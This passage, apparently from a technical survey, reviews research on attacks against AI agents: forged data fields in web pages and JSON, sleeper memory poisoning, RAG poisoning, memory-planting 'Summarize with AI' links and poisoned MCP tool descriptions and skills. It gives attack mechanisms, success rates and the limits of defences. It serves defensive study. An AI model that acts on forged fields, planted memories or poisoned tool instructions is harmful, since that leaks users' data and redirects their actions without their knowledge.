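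Confirmation also protects only users who leave it on. The Hacker News' *Researchers Say Claude for Chrome Flaw Lets Rogue Extensions Trigger Gmail Reads* (2026), which covers a different weakness in the same extension, describes an "Act without asking" mode that shows no approval prompt.

### Random identifiers in ChatGPT Atlas

The click attack failed against ChatGPT Atlas, OpenAI's browser. Atlas gives each element a random identifier at runtime, so someone who writes a review in advance can't know the purchase button's identifier. The paper's example identifier ends in eight characters that look like hexadecimal digits. If all eight are random, a single guess has about a 1 in 4.3 billion chance of being right.

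Choi and colleagues added random identifiers to the web page data in their benchmark, and the attack's success rate fell to 0% for all six models when the forgery had a wrong identifier or an old-style number. Forgeries with the correct identifier succeeded 60% to 100% of the time. For Opus 4.5, the rate was 73.3%, compared with 33.3% for the original attack. The models had become no better at detecting forgeries, so the protection depends entirely on the attacker not knowing the identifier.

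The researchers adapted the idea to JSON by adding a random suffix to every field name and telling the model to trust only fields with that suffix. Attack success rates fell to between 0% and 3.0%, and in this case stayed that low even when the attacker had the right suffix.

Random identifiers protect against little besides forged identifiers. Mascellino (2026) reported in *Researchers Trick AI Browsers Into Leaking Credentials* that the security company LayerX used another method to get several AI browsers, including Atlas, to bypass their guardrails.

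### Nine defences

To test defences in a working agent, Choi and colleagues used AgentDojo, a benchmark that simulates an agent's email, files, chat, banking and travel bookings. They ran GPT-5.2 on 96 ordinary tasks, with 935 instruction injections from AgentDojo and 108 forgeries of their own. With no added defence, the instruction injections succeeded 0.2% of the time and the forgeries 49.1%. Across the defences, the highest success rates were 0.7% for instruction injections and 50.0% for forgeries.

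That contrast overstates how close instruction injection is to being solved, because the 935 attacks came from a fixed set that wasn't adapted to each defence. The 49.1% doesn't depend on this comparison. The researchers used the same 108 forgeries throughout, so an attacker who tailored them to one defence might do better.

The table below lists nine types of defence, with the paper's assessment of each and the success rate of forgeries against the version tested. The researchers tested sanitisation only on models answering questions, not on the full agent.

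| Defence | Version tested | Can it prevent forgeries? | Forgeries that succeeded |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Model hardening | GPT-5.2's own training | no | 49.1% |
| Input guardrail | Llama Prompt Guard 2 | no | 50.0% |
| Output guardrail | AlignmentCheck | no | 45.4% |
| Plan-then-execute | IsolateGPT | no | 40.7% |
| Dual-LLM | CaMeL without policies | no | 25.0% |
| Agent sandboxing | Progent | yes, with detailed policies | 22.2% |
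| Data-flow tracking | CaMeL, normal and strict | yes, with detailed policies | 23.1% and 0% |
| Randomisation | random suffixes on field names | yes, for named fields only | 28.7% |
| Sanitisation | removal of separator-like characters | yes, at a large cost | 0–3.0% (JSON), 0–26.7% (web) |

Hardening trains a model to keep instructions apart from data, so it fails against a forged author's name, which is data. Input guardrails scan for planted commands, which the forgeries don't contain. Prompt Guard flagged 326 of the 935 instruction injections and none of the forgeries. AlignmentCheck compares the agent's actions with the user's request, and here the actions matched. It allowed 94 of the 108 forgeries and referred the other 14 to a human, but it identified the forged data as the problem in only one of those, so a reviewer would have been looking for the wrong thing in the other 13. The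 paper lists no separate cost for these three defences. It suggests that developers could extend the training of models and classifiers to cover forged data.

In a plan-then-execute system, the agent decides on its steps before it reads any outside data. A forgery changes the values those steps use, such as which file to open, but not the steps themselves. The agent could set those values in advance too, but then it couldn't respond to anything it found along the way.

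In a dual-LLM system, the main model chooses the tool calls and never sees untrusted text, while a quarantined model with no tools reads that text and extracts values from it. Forgeries caused the quarantined model to extract the wrong value, and the main model then acted on it.

Sandboxing limits an agent's actions regardless of what led to them. Progent stopped a forgery whenever its policy happened to restrict the argument the attacker had changed. A policy that restricted every risky argument would stop far more forgeries, but someone has to write and maintain it for every tool, and Choi and colleagues know of no practical way to generate such policies automatically with high accuracy. The agent completed 81.4% of its ordinary tasks with Progent and 86.5% without any added defence.

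Data-flow tracking records where each value came from and checks that record before the agent acts. The system CaMeL works this way. Its strict version was the only defence that stopped every forgery, but it left the agent able to complete just 36.5% of its ordinary tasks. The normal version let 23.1% of forgeries through. The researchers traced this to a bug that dropped the record of origin when the quarantined model extracted a value, and they reported it to CaMeL's developers.

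With randomisation, agents still completed 83.3% of tasks, and the method needed no hand-written policies. It failed mainly when the agent had to process a whole list. For instance, when asked for the total of all transactions, the model included a forged transaction even though its fields lacked the right suffix. The method also can't protect formats without named fields or identifiers, such as Markdown text.

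Sanitisation removes anything that might pass for a separator. Many characters can, so it also removes parts of links and file paths that the agent needs. On harmless questions, the models' accuracy fell from 81–85% to 68–72% with JSON, and from 98–100% to 67–81% with web pages.

The verdicts describe what each type of defence could do if built well, and they don't always match the measurements. Forgeries succeeded 28.7% of the time against randomisation, which is rated as preventing them, and 25.0% of the time against the dual-LLM design, which is rated as failing. Across these two defences, Progent and the normal version of CaMeL, between 24 and 31 of 108 forgeries succeeded, so the results give little reason to prefer one of the four on security alone. An engineer choosing today would do better to compare their drawbacks, and randomisation is an easy first step wherever the data has named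 fields.

### Later defences and the vendors' response

Much of the research on defences still draws the line between instructions and data. *LTBD* (2026) marks that line with separators whose meaning a model learns in training, so that an attacker can't reproduce them by typing something similar. Forging separators, the attacker's main technique, raised the attack success rate on a small open-weight model only from 0.00% to 0.48%, which is encouraging. To stop agent data injection, however, a harness would need such separators around the trusted fields inside each tool result.

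*PROVISO* (Yan, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a controller that checks each proposed action against the source of its content. If a user asks an agent to pay account B and an invoice names account C, the controller should reject a payment to C, because the user never authorised that recipient. This would help against a forged payee when the user has named the real one. But the controller puts everything a tool returns into one "external" class, so it treats the name of a comment's author and the comment's text alike. If the user asks for "the maintainer's fix", the controller has no separate, more trusted record of who the maintainer is.

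Adding a written warning to untrusted text is less reliable. In *The Envelope Layer*, Han (2026) found that such warnings made agents much less likely to act on malicious messages from other agents, but that a forged sender line weakened the effect.

A more drastic approach is to keep strangers' text away from the agent. *Untrusted Content Masking for Web Agents with Security Guarantees* (2026) replaces the parts of a web page that users wrote, such as reviews and comments, with placeholders. This should stop the click attack completely, since the forged button would never reach the model. But the user in the demonstration wanted a summary of the reviews, which the agent can't provide unless another component reads them.

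Choi and colleagues reported their attacks to the four developers before submitting the paper. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic acknowledged the reports, and Nanobrowser had not replied when the paper appeared. Choi told The Hacker News in July that the three companies had confirmed the attack was valid, but that his team had "not been informed of any fix, whether shipped or planned". By then, no one had publicly reported any use of agent data injection outside research.

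Promptfoo, a company that makes security tests for AI applications, notes that the benchmark figures come from the researchers and that nobody has independently verified them. The researchers published the benchmark but withheld working scripts for the attacks on real products, so outsiders can repeat the measurements more easily than the demonstrations. The figures also cover models that their developers have since replaced. In *Agent Data Injection*, a post on his laboratory's website, Choi writes that the click attack still works on newer models, including Claude Opus 4.8. He doesn't give a success rate, so it is unclear whether newer models' large gains against planted commands extend, even partly, to forged data.

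## False entries that outlast the conversation: sleeper memory poisoning

A planted command or forged comment usually has to work in the session in which the agent reads it. But many assistants now have a long-term memory, much like the example agent's notes, and their software copies text from it into later contexts.

### How an assistant writes and reads memories

Yang, Bullwinkel and colleagues (2026), in *MemoryDojo*, a benchmark for attacks on memory, describe the process in two formulas. Let Mₜ be the state of the memory after session t, xₜ the user's request in that session, and τₜ the full record of the session, including everything the agent's tools returned. Before the session, the system retrieves

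cₜ = ρ(Mₜ₋₁, xₜ)

and after it, the system writes

Mₜ = U(Mₜ₋₁, τₜ)

The harness adds the retrieved text cₜ to the user's request before the model runs. ρ stands for any search method, and U for any mix of extracting, merging and summarising. Because τₜ includes tool results, a web page that the agent reads in one session is an input to U, and in any later session ρ can retrieve whatever U kept from it.

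Real assistants also write memories in the middle of a session. *From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory* (Dash, Ge and colleagues, 2026) lists four triggers. The agent may write a memory when it is explicitly told to remember something, when a standing policy in the system prompt calls for it (often one as vague as "save relevant information"), when it shortens a context that has grown too long, or when it turns a completed task into a reusable procedure. In all but the first case, the model decides what is worth keeping.

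Systems also differ in how they retrieve memories. *Hidden in Memory* (Pulipaka, Hlebik and colleagues, 2026) reports that ChatGPT puts every stored memory into the context. Mem0, an open-source memory system, converts memories and requests into embeddings, which are lists of numbers that lie close together when texts have similar meanings. It then returns the memories closest to the request. Other systems use a second model to pick the relevant memories.

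A memory can easily lose its source. Suppose the example agent reads an issue in which a stranger claims that the project's Windows builds need a certain download. A summary might shorten this to "Windows builds need the download", with no mention of the stranger. *Memory Provenance Laundering in LLM Agents* (2026) describes this failure, in which the part that triggers an action survives while the suspicious wording and the source disappear. The attacker doesn't have to imitate a trusted field, as they would when forging a maintainer's comment, because the memory system removes the signs that the claim is untrusted.

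### From one document to many conversations

In the attack that Pulipaka and colleagues call sleeper memory poisoning, the attacker controls one document, web page, email or code repository that the user gives to the assistant. Through it, the attacker tries to make the assistant store a fabricated memory about the user, for instance that the user always wants exported files uploaded to a particular server. The memory has no effect until a later request makes it relevant. The attacker can't see the user's memories, the system prompt or the model's weights, and takes no part in the later conversation.

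The researchers used one template, into which an attacker can insert any target memory. An automated search had refined the template against a different model. They tested it on 700 pairs of documents and target memories. In 500 pairs, the memory concerned the user's preferences, beliefs or personal details, and in the other 200 it concerned an agent's actions, such as how to handle files. To study the later stages separately, they used 400 of the target memories in new sessions without the document. Half of the requests in those sessions were on a topic related to the memory.

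The table gives the rates when the assistant manages its own memory, with a second model choosing what to retrieve. The last three columns cover memories about actions.

| Model | Preference memory written | Action memory written | Retrieved, related request | Acted on once retrieved, related request | Acted on once retrieved, unrelated request |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5.4 | 99.4% | 97.0% | 98% | 83% | 14% |
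| GPT-5.5 | 99.8% | 91.5% | 96% | 79% | 13% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 64.2% | 6.5% | 94% | 60% | 6% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 88.6% | 67.0% | 95% | 89% | 17% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 95.0% | 81.0% | 95% | 82% | 12% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 96.2% | 88.5% | 95% | 80% | 11% |

(For DeepSeek's preference memories, the paper also gives 82.2% in another place.)

Poisoned memories caused the attacker's intended action in 60–89% of evaluations, according to the paper's abstract. That range applies only when the system has already retrieved the memory and the request is related to it. Across related and unrelated requests, the action occurred in 45.5% of 1,200 runs. Pulipaka and colleagues think the attack works because a relevant memory looks like useful background, so the model can follow it and still appear to do what the user asked.

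The write rates depend on the harness as well as the model. GPT-5.5 stored far fewer planted memories when the researchers gave it a Claude-style or Gemini-style arrangement of documents and memory tools. Rates also fell for most models when a separate program decided what to store, because the attack then had to get past two components.

### Multiplying the stages

An attack succeeds only if all three stages do:

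P(success) = P(written) × P(retrieved, if written) × P(used, if retrieved)

Pulipaka and colleagues did this calculation for one fixed attack, whose write rates differ somewhat from those in the table. For GPT-5.4 with action memories and related requests, the result is 0.81 × 0.901 × 0.863, or about 63%. For unrelated requests, it is 0.79 × 0.139 × 0.273, or about 3%.

These results cover one later request, but users make many. Once the false memory has been written, each related request is another chance for it to be retrieved and used. If a GPT-5.4 user made three related requests, and the chances were independent, the attack would succeed at least once with probability 0.81 × (1 − 0.222³), or about 80%, which is almost the 81% probability that the memory is written. In the long run, the write rate therefore matters most, and a defence that only makes retrieval a little less likely will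 mostly delay the harm.

Claude Sonnet 4.6 shows why it helps to block false memories before they are stored. For action memories and related requests, the attack's overall success rate was 3%, because Claude stored only three of 100 memories. All three were later retrieved, and Claude acted on them. For preference memories, which look more innocent, the overall rate was 52%. Claude often refused openly and told the user about the planted instruction, whereas the other models mostly ignored it without comment. Open refusal is more useful because it alerts the user that the document is suspect.

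The retrieval method matters most for unrelated requests. Embedding search returned action memories for at least 98% of unrelated requests, even when it could return only five of 40 to 60 memories. The researchers estimate from this that Gemini's overall rate for unrelated requests would rise from 5% to 27.5%. That estimate is probably too high, because it assumes that Gemini would use every retrieved memory as often as it used the few that the second model picked as relevant. When the researchers put all memories into Gemini's context, the overall rate was only 7%.

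They also tried some of their successful attacks on the public websites. ChatGPT and Claude each stored the planted memory in 24 of 25 cases, and Kimi in 22 of 25. This confirms that the attack works on real products, but the results give little indication of how often it would work in general, because the researchers chose attacks that had already succeeded.

### Detecting a planted memory from activations

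A model's activations are the intermediate numbers it computes while processing text. Pulipaka and colleagues trained probes, which are small classifiers, to detect from these numbers whether a document contained their attack. They scored the probes by AUROC, the probability that a probe gives a higher score to a random poisoned document than to a random clean one, where guessing would give 0.5. The best single-layer probes reached 0.93 to 0.99 across six models, and 125 training documents were enough to get above 0.95. The signal was strongest in the middle and later layers.

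Probes don't transfer easily between models. With a simple method of matching two models' activations, a probe from one model scored close to chance on the other (0.48 to 0.54). Rotating one model's activations to line up with the other's raised the scores to between 0.74 and 0.85. Poisoning attempts therefore seem to leave partly similar traces in different models.

A vendor could run such a probe before allowing a memory write. An operator who uses a model through a vendor's public service usually can't, because the service doesn't expose the activations. Even a probe with a high AUROC can raise many false alarms. If one document in 10,000 is poisoned and a probe wrongly flags 1% of clean ones, it will flag about a hundred clean documents for each poisoned one. The probes also learned to recognise documents containing an instruction to store something, so they might miss a false statement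 with no such instruction.

### Does a better memory mean a larger attack surface?

Dash and colleagues compared two open-source agents, OpenClaw and HERMES, both running GPT-OSS-120B. HERMES saves information more freely and loads its memories into the system prompt at the start of every session. OpenClaw saves more selectively and retrieves memories only when the agent calls a search tool. On average, attacks planted a memory in 34% of cases on OpenClaw and 67% on HERMES. Once planted, the memory affected a later session in 17% of cases on OpenClaw and 65% on HERMES. Multiplying these two rates for each of the five attack types that apply to both agents, then averaging the results, gives an overall success rate of about 5% for OpenClaw and 44% for HERMES.

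The difference was largest for false facts written to look like ordinary reference material, which OpenClaw stored in 8% of cases and HERMES in 65%. Dash and colleagues conclude that agents that write and retrieve memories more freely, to do better on long tasks, are proportionally easier to poison. Their experiments support the claim that these agents are easier to poison, but two agents are too few to show that the risk rises proportionally. The researchers didn't measure whether freer use of memory improved performance.

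Yang and colleagues provide some evidence on that question with MemoryDojo, which runs an agent through a series of ordinary tasks and adds the attacker's text to a single tool result in an early session. The memory keeps changing as the agent works. The table shows results for GPT-5.6 Luna with five memory systems, after an automated process had tuned the attack to each one.

| Memory system | Attack stored | Retrieved in later tasks | Later tasks affected | Runs affected at least once |
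| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A-MEM | 97.9% | 93.4% | 44.0% | 71.0% |
| Graphiti | 100% | 30.6% | 9.3% | 30.1% |
| Letta | 95.7% | 72.2% | 46.3% | 50.5% |
| Mem0 | 77.4% | 71.7% | 21.0% | 39.8% |
| Memora | 98.9% | 92.8% | 29.8% | 66.7% |

Graphiti stored the attack every time but seldom retrieved it. It keeps the text of past sessions, but its searches return short facts about how things are related. In one run that the researchers inspected, those facts did not include the attack.

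Older, fuller memories were harder to poison. When the researchers first loaded about 50 harmless conversations and mixed tasks from four domains, such as banking and travel, the attack affected at most 5.3% of later tasks with any system, and none with Letta. But 45% of the runs with Memora were affected at least once. In these runs, A-MEM and Memora retrieved the attack most often and also answered the most questions about the old conversations correctly (77% and 75%, against 64–70% for the others). Graphiti retrieved it least often, yet completed the most tasks. So retrieving memories more readily seems to help an agent recall old conversations, but an agent may not need to do so to complete its tasks well.

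### Links that plant recommendations

Companies already try to plant memories for advertising. Microsoft (2026) examined links to AI assistants in email traffic over 60 days and found 50 different prompts, from 31 companies, designed to influence an assistant's memory. The links were typically behind buttons labelled "Summarize with AI". Clicking one opened the user's assistant with a prompt already filled in, with instructions to write a summary and remember the company as a trusted source. All the companies were real businesses, and one sold security products. Free software can generate these buttons, so a website owner needs no technical skill to add one.

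These prompts arrive in the user's turn, though the user didn't write them. A model trained to distrust instructions in tool results therefore has little reason to be suspicious.

Microsoft counted attempts rather than successes, so its count is good evidence that companies want to do this but doesn't show how many users received biased advice. Microsoft reports that the technique's effectiveness varied between assistants and over time, and that in several cases it could no longer reproduce behaviour that others had reported in its own Copilot. As with the Arena's concealed attacks, victims may not notice. In Microsoft's invented example, a finance chief asks for a comparison of cloud providers weeks after clicking such a button.

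### Shared document collections

Stored context can also come from a shared collection, such as a company wiki. In retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), software searches the collection for passages that match a question and adds them to the context. Someone who can edit one page may influence the answers everybody else gets, without getting an assistant to store anything.

A planted document works only if the search ranks it high enough to return it for the target question and the model then gives the answer the attacker wants, even if the search also returns correct passages. Wording the document like the question helps it rank high, and stating the false answer plainly makes the model more likely to repeat it. *PoisonedRAG*, which Zou, Geng and colleagues presented at a security conference in 2025, is the best-known early study of this attack. It treats the choice of planted texts as an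 optimisation problem and reports a success rate of about 90% with five texts per question, according to Karunanidhi's summary in *Utility Under Attack* (2026).

Karunanidhi's own experiment suggests that an attacker needs much less effort. He used an agent's memory rather than a wiki, but the memory also ranks entries largely by their similarity to the question. For each of 120 questions, he had a model write three short exchanges that stated a wrong answer in ordinary language, such as the wrong number of playlists on the user's music account. He didn't optimise the text, and it contained no instructions. These 360 entries, 1.2% of the memory, lowered the agent's accuracy from 85% to 30%. The attacker does have to know roughly what users will ask, but this is easy to guess for some agents, such as a support assistant.

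The system under attack screened every entry before storing it. The screen rejected none of the 360 false entries, though it catches 83% of indirect prompt injections in other tests. Karunanidhi argues that no screen that examines only the text could do much better, because recognising a false answer requires comparing it with the true one. This seems right for facts about a particular user or company, which a model can't check against general knowledge. He was testing his own company's product, though the results were unfavourable to it, and nobody seems to have repeated the experiment.

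### Recording where a memory came from

If the text alone can't reveal a false memory, its origin may help. Karunanidhi's system labels each entry by the channel it arrived through and ranks entries by a weighted sum:

score = a × similarity + b × trust

An untrusted entry outranks a trusted one when its advantage in similarity is greater than b/a times the difference in trust, where a is the weight on similarity and b is the weight on trust. With the product's default weights, that threshold was 0.175. Wording the false entries like the questions raised their similarity by 0.32, so the defence had no measurable effect.

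Raising the weight b brought accuracy back up from 32% to 70% in a memory where most of the untrusted entries were harmless. But when the correct answers had also come from untrusted channels, such as web pages, the search returned none of those answers and accuracy fell to 4%. Karunanidhi found no weight that worked in both cases. He proposes limiting how many retrieved entries may come from untrusted channels, but hasn't built this.

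Labels that record a memory's origin also need to stay accurate when the text is summarised or repeated. *Securing LLM-Agent Long-Term Memory Against Poisoning* (2026) describes three ways to disguise an untrusted origin: through the agent's own summaries, through a trusted tool that repeats the text, and through several planted sources that seem to confirm each other. Such attacks succeeded up to 68% of the time against existing defences. The paper's design, which fixes the origin label when the memory is written and makes it hard to upgrade later, reduced this to 0% on its benchmark. *MemLineage* (2026) instead signs each entry cryptographically and records which earlier entries it derives from, which takes less than a millisecond per operation. A signature can show that nobody has altered an entry since the system stored it, but not that the entry is true.

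### Approving what goes in

A harness can also keep doubtful memories from being stored. Torres, Shrestha and Misra (2026), in *When Agents Remember Too Much*, attacked email assistants with messages such as an announcement of a colleague's new address. The assistants stored the attack about 98% of the time. Their defence, AM-Sentry, uses a language model to score each candidate memory and applies a fixed rule to the scores. They report that it greatly reduces the attack's success with little loss of usefulness.

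The details of the rule matter, though. The middle of AM-Sentry's three settings calculates

usefulness = 0.6 × utility + 0.4 × trust

vulnerability = type × (1 − origin)

and stores the memory if usefulness is above 0.4 and vulnerability is below 0.6. An instruction scores 1.0 for type, and an untrusted email scores 0.2 for origin, so an instruction from a stranger has a vulnerability of 0.8 and the rule rejects it. But contact information scores only 0.1 for type, so a false address from the same stranger has a vulnerability of 0.08. If the model judges the address essential for future tasks, its usefulness is at least 0.6, and the rule accepts it. The strictest setting should do better here, because it checks separately whether a memory could redirect messages.

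Pulipaka and colleagues didn't systematically test asking the user to approve each write, which seems an obvious remedy. They did test a standing instruction that told the model not to store anything from a document unless the user confirmed it, but GPT-5.4 still stored 96.8% of the planted preference memories. A more elaborate instruction lowered the rate for Kimi to 6.2%, but an attack adapted to that instruction raised it to 64.6%. For approval to work, the harness probably has to enforce it.

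The request for approval also has to be specific. In one attack that Dash and colleagues tested, the planted text instructs the assistant to wait until the user says something like "yes" in normal conversation and to treat that as permission to store the memory. The attack worked in 68% of cases on OpenClaw and 76% on HERMES. A separate dialog showing the exact memory and the document it came from would avoid this. But users would still have to read it, and if the assistant saves many memories, they would soon get used to clicking "accept".

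### Expiry and separate stores

Deleting memories after a fixed time would limit how long an attack can last, but it would also delete things the user wants kept. None of these studies tested this defense, but Yang and colleagues' results suggest it would help Letta most. In their runs with mixed tasks, the attack's effect weakened over time in four of the five memory systems without any such deletion, but with Letta it still affected about 15% of tasks more than 30 sessions later.

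When an agent acts on a planted memory, the system may store a record of that action, which repeats the attacker's text in a new entry with a new date. With the tuned attacks, between 37% and 63% of the retrievals that returned the attack included at least one such copy. An expiry rule therefore has to date a memory from its original source, not from the latest entry. Microsoft advises users to look through their saved memories and delete any they don't recognise, but deleting the original may leave the copies in place.

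Keeping a separate memory store for each source or type of work would limit how far an attack can spread. In Yang and colleagues' mixed runs, all domains shared one memory, and in four of the five systems the attack sometimes affected tasks outside its own domain. A separate store for each domain would prevent this, but a poisoned banking memory would still affect banking tasks. With stores separated by source, an agent that ignores everything from outside will also miss correct answers that came from there, a drawback Karunanidhi measured.

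A less restrictive option is to let the agent read such memories but not act on them alone. *Memory Provenance Laundering in LLM Agents* proposes such a check, in which a memory keeps the limited authority of its original source, no matter how useful the memory is. The example agent could then recall that someone recommended a download for Windows builds, but it would need the maintainer's permission to run it.

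## Tool descriptions that carry instructions: MCPTox

An agent's context contains its tool descriptions from the start, because the model needs them to know what it can do, while issues, emails and saved memories enter as the agent works. Anyone who writes a tool description can therefore influence every step the agent takes. Placing instructions in a tool description is called tool poisoning, and the Model Context Protocol (MCP), which most agents use to connect to outside tools, makes it fairly easy.

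### How a server announces its tools

Anthropic introduced the Model Context Protocol (MCP) in 2024, and SecurityWeek (2026) describes it as the de facto standard for connecting agents to business tools. An MCP server is a program that offers tools. A component of the agent's harness, called the client, requests a list of tools from each server. The server returns each tool's name, its description in ordinary language and the arguments it accepts, and the client puts all of this into the context.

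The model picks a tool by reading the descriptions, which is why the Model Context Protocol (2026) specification calls tools "model-controlled". The client then sends the call to the right server. This lets an agent use a tool that didn't exist when its model was trained. But a developer can't simply train the model to ignore descriptions, because it then couldn't use unfamiliar tools.

### Influence without a call

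Suppose the outside company's server gives the example agent a tool for converting time zones, and the tool's description says that all messages about failed builds must go to a certain address. The maintainer asks the agent to tell a colleague about the Windows problem. The model has no reason to convert a time, but the description is in its context, so it may put that address into its call to the messaging tool instead of the colleague's. The log will show only the call to the messaging tool, which the operator trusts. Running the time-zone tool in a sandbox wouldn't help, because its code never runs.

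A hostile tool result, like those in the Arena, reaches the model only after the agent calls the tool. It also has the lowest rank in the context, whereas a tool description can share the rank of the operator's instructions. Training a model to distrust tool results may therefore do little against a poisoned description.

In one variant of tool poisoning, discussed in *Model Context Protocol Threat Modeling and Analyzing Vulnerabilities to Prompt Injection* (Huang, Huang and colleagues, 2026), a tool's description changes after the operator approves it. Security researchers call this a rug pull. The approved description is harmless, but the publisher, or someone who has broken into the publisher's systems, later replaces it. The new text may arrive without any action by the operator, because an agent set to use the latest version of a server fetches new versions every time it loads (Help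 Net Security, *One in four MCP servers opens AI agent security to code execution*, 2026).

In another variant, preference manipulation, the attacker only tries to get the model to choose a tool more often. The description might claim that the tool is the most reliable of its kind. If the claim works, the tool's publisher receives more calls and whatever data the agent puts in them. Such claims are hard to forbid because every tool description partly serves to advertise the tool.

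### The MCPTox benchmark

*MCPTox* (Wang, Gao and colleagues, August 2025) was the first large test of tool poisoning. The researchers collected 353 tools from 45 real MCP servers and produced 1,348 test cases, although their counts for the separate types of case add up to 1,497. Each case pairs a harmless request with one poisoned tool. Language models drafted the cases from examples, and the researchers checked by hand that the server's real tools could carry out the harmful action.

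The cases use three types of tool description. The first type belongs to a tool the user needs, such as a clock, and contains an instruction for the agent to do something harmful with another tool first. The second belongs to a tool that looks like a background process and sets a rule for related work, such as requiring the agent to read a private key before any file operation. The third contains an instruction to change an argument in a legitimate call, such as the recipient of an email.

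For each case, the researchers added the poisoned description to the server's real ones, gave the model the request and recorded the tool call it produced. An attack succeeded if the model called a legitimate tool in the way the attacker wanted. The benchmark therefore measures the model alone, without the approval prompts or other checks a client might add.

Wang and colleagues tested 16 models, four of them both with and without reasoning, for a total of 20 settings. The average attack success rate was 36.5%, ranging from 5.1% for Qwen3-14B without reasoning to 72.8% for OpenAI's o1-mini. Attacks that altered an argument in a tool call worked best, with an average success rate of 46.7%. Wang and colleagues suggest that these are harder for a model to detect because it still calls the tool the user wanted.

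The models almost never refused. Claude 3.7 Sonnet refused most often, in less than 3% of cases. When attacks failed, the model usually carried out the user's request without mentioning the planted instruction, so the user would not have learned that a server was malicious. In another 18.9% of failures, the model called the poisoned tool itself, which Wang and colleagues also consider risky. That seems too strict when the user asked for the time and the model called a tool that claimed to give it.

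More emphatic wording raised the success rate by only two or three percentage points on average, and sometimes lowered it. Attacks that altered an argument succeeded 47.7% of the time against Claude 3.7 Sonnet, but only 6.4% when a tag marked the instruction as important.

### Are more capable models easier to poison?

Wang and colleagues conclude that more capable models are often more vulnerable, because the attack exploits their ability to follow instructions. Their best evidence comes from the Qwen3 models, whose reasoning mode they could switch on and off.

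| Qwen3 model | Attacks that succeeded, reasoning off | Attacks that succeeded, reasoning on |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 8B | 14.0% | 41.8% |
| 14B | 5.1% | 27.1% |
| 32B | 23.7% | 58.5% |
| 235B | 17.2% | 50.6% |

Reasoning made all of these models much more vulnerable. The effect of size is far less clear, since the 14B model did better than the 8B and the 235B did better than the 32B. Some weak models may have low attack success rates more because they can't carry out the malicious instructions than because they resist them. Only 14.9% of the attacks succeeded against GPT-3.5 Turbo, but a model that has trouble applying a rule from one tool's description to another tool's arguments will also have trouble applying a malicious one.

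The researchers also took planted commands from InjecAgent, an older benchmark for hostile tool results, and put them in tool descriptions. The commands succeeded against Qwen3-8B 0.1% of the time with reasoning and never without it. Wang and colleagues think they failed because they didn't specify when to act. A command in a tool result is the last thing the model read, whereas one in a description sits in a long list and needs a condition that connects it to the user's request. They tested only one model, but the result suggests that a good score on tests with hostile tool results is weak evidence of resistance to poisoned descriptions.

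### Tests of MCP clients

These measurements are all from 2025, on models that their developers have since replaced. Huang and colleagues tested seven MCP clients in November 2025, most of them with newer models. They set up a malicious server with four poisoned tools, whose descriptions were written to make the agent read private files, log the user's activity, show a disguised link, and download and run a script. The table counts the researchers' verdicts on the four attacks.

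| Client | Prevented | Partly successful | Successful |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Desktop | 3 | 1 | 0 |
| Claude Code | 3 | 1 | 0 |
| Continue | 3 | 1 | 0 |
| Gemini CLI | 3 | 1 | 0 |
| Cline | 3 | 0 | 1 |
| Langflow | 1 | 3 | 0 |
| Cursor | 0 | 0 | 4 |

Huang and colleagues name Claude Desktop and Cline as the most secure clients. Their own verdicts don't really support ranking Cline, which ran the script, above Continue, Gemini CLI or Claude Code. However, Cline and Cursor ran it only when explicitly instructed to, so it is unclear how much the tool description contributed. Gemini CLI and Claude Code resisted the disguised link because they run in a terminal that can't display disguised links.

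The researchers also argue that the choice of client matters more than the choice of model. The client has some effect, since Claude Desktop and Claude Code both ran Claude Sonnet 4.5 and got different verdicts on two of the four attacks. But Cursor, the client that did worst, used its own default selection of models, so the models may explain some of its failures. In the other clients, much of the protection came from the model. Claude Desktop didn't check tool descriptions, and the private files stayed safe because the model refused to read them.

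Those refusals suggest that newer models recognise poisoned descriptions more often than the models in MCPTox did. The evidence is weak, though, because Huang and colleagues marked their planted instructions with conspicuous tags, similar to the one that backfired against Claude 3.7 Sonnet. They also report one verdict per attack and client instead of a success rate.

*MCP Pitfall Lab* (Hao and Tan, 2026) does give success rates, but for four older models from the GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 families. Poisoned descriptions succeeded in 22.6% of 860 runs. Malicious servers that attacked through their tools' behaviour succeeded 34.5% of the time, and instructions hidden in images 38.7% of the time. Neither study tested a model released in 2026. The progress that such models made in the Arena's later rounds may not extend to poisoned descriptions.

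### Skills

Many agents can also load skills, which are packages of written instructions, often with scripts. A skill for the example agent might explain how to prepare a software release and include a script that builds it. The text goes into the context when the agent needs it, and the scripts run with the agent's permissions.

Skills are harder to screen than tool descriptions. A tool description only has to explain what the tool does, so an instruction to read a private key stands out. Because a skill is made up of instructions, a scanner has to work out which ones the user wouldn't want.

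It is also harder to find out afterwards what a skill did. According to a Help Net Security article based on a white paper from the security company Noma, defenders can match each MCP call to its result but can't trace a later action to a particular instruction in a skill. The contrast is slightly less sharp than Noma suggests, because a poisoned tool description also works through the context, as a skill does, and in MCPTox the agent never had to call the poisoned tool.

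Skills have one advantage over MCP servers in that a publisher can't easily change a skill after approval, because skills are usually files that a user updates by hand.

Unknown publishers can reach many agents with a skill. Constantin (2026), in *A fake AI agent skill passed every security scanner*, reported that the security company AIR got a fake skill past scanners from Cisco and NVIDIA. By AIR's count, the skill reached 26,000 agents. Because it was harmless, the experiment shows more clearly how far a skill can spread than how well the scanners detect malicious ones.

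### The Ox Security survey

Ox Security, which sells software security products, has published the largest count so far of malicious components for agents. According to Infosecurity Magazine, the company analysed 542,207 open-source components between July and October 2026. They included MCP servers, skills, and packages from npm and PyPI, the main public collections of JavaScript and Python code. Some of its findings concern the components it flagged as suspicious:

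| Finding | Flagged MCP servers | Flagged skills |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Prompt injection or tool poisoning | 22% | 26% |
| Code that runs on installation or import | 16% | 0% |

In addition, 44% of the skills contained instructions to send data out.

The percentages, including the 22% for MCP servers, apply only to components that Ox had already found suspicious. The magazine's report gives neither the number of these components nor the test Ox used. If Ox had flagged 1% of all MCP servers, for example, only about 0.2% of all servers would contain prompt injection or tool poisoning. The survey is better evidence about the form attacks take. Among flagged skills, all the danger that Ox identified at installation was in the text, so a scanner that looks only for malicious code would miss it.

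An older study with a clearer denominator, cited by Huang and colleagues, examined 1,899 open-source MCP servers and found signs of tool poisoning in 5.5% of them, or about 104. These signs don't prove poisoning, since an honest developer may also write a description with forceful instructions.

### Pinning versions and showing changes

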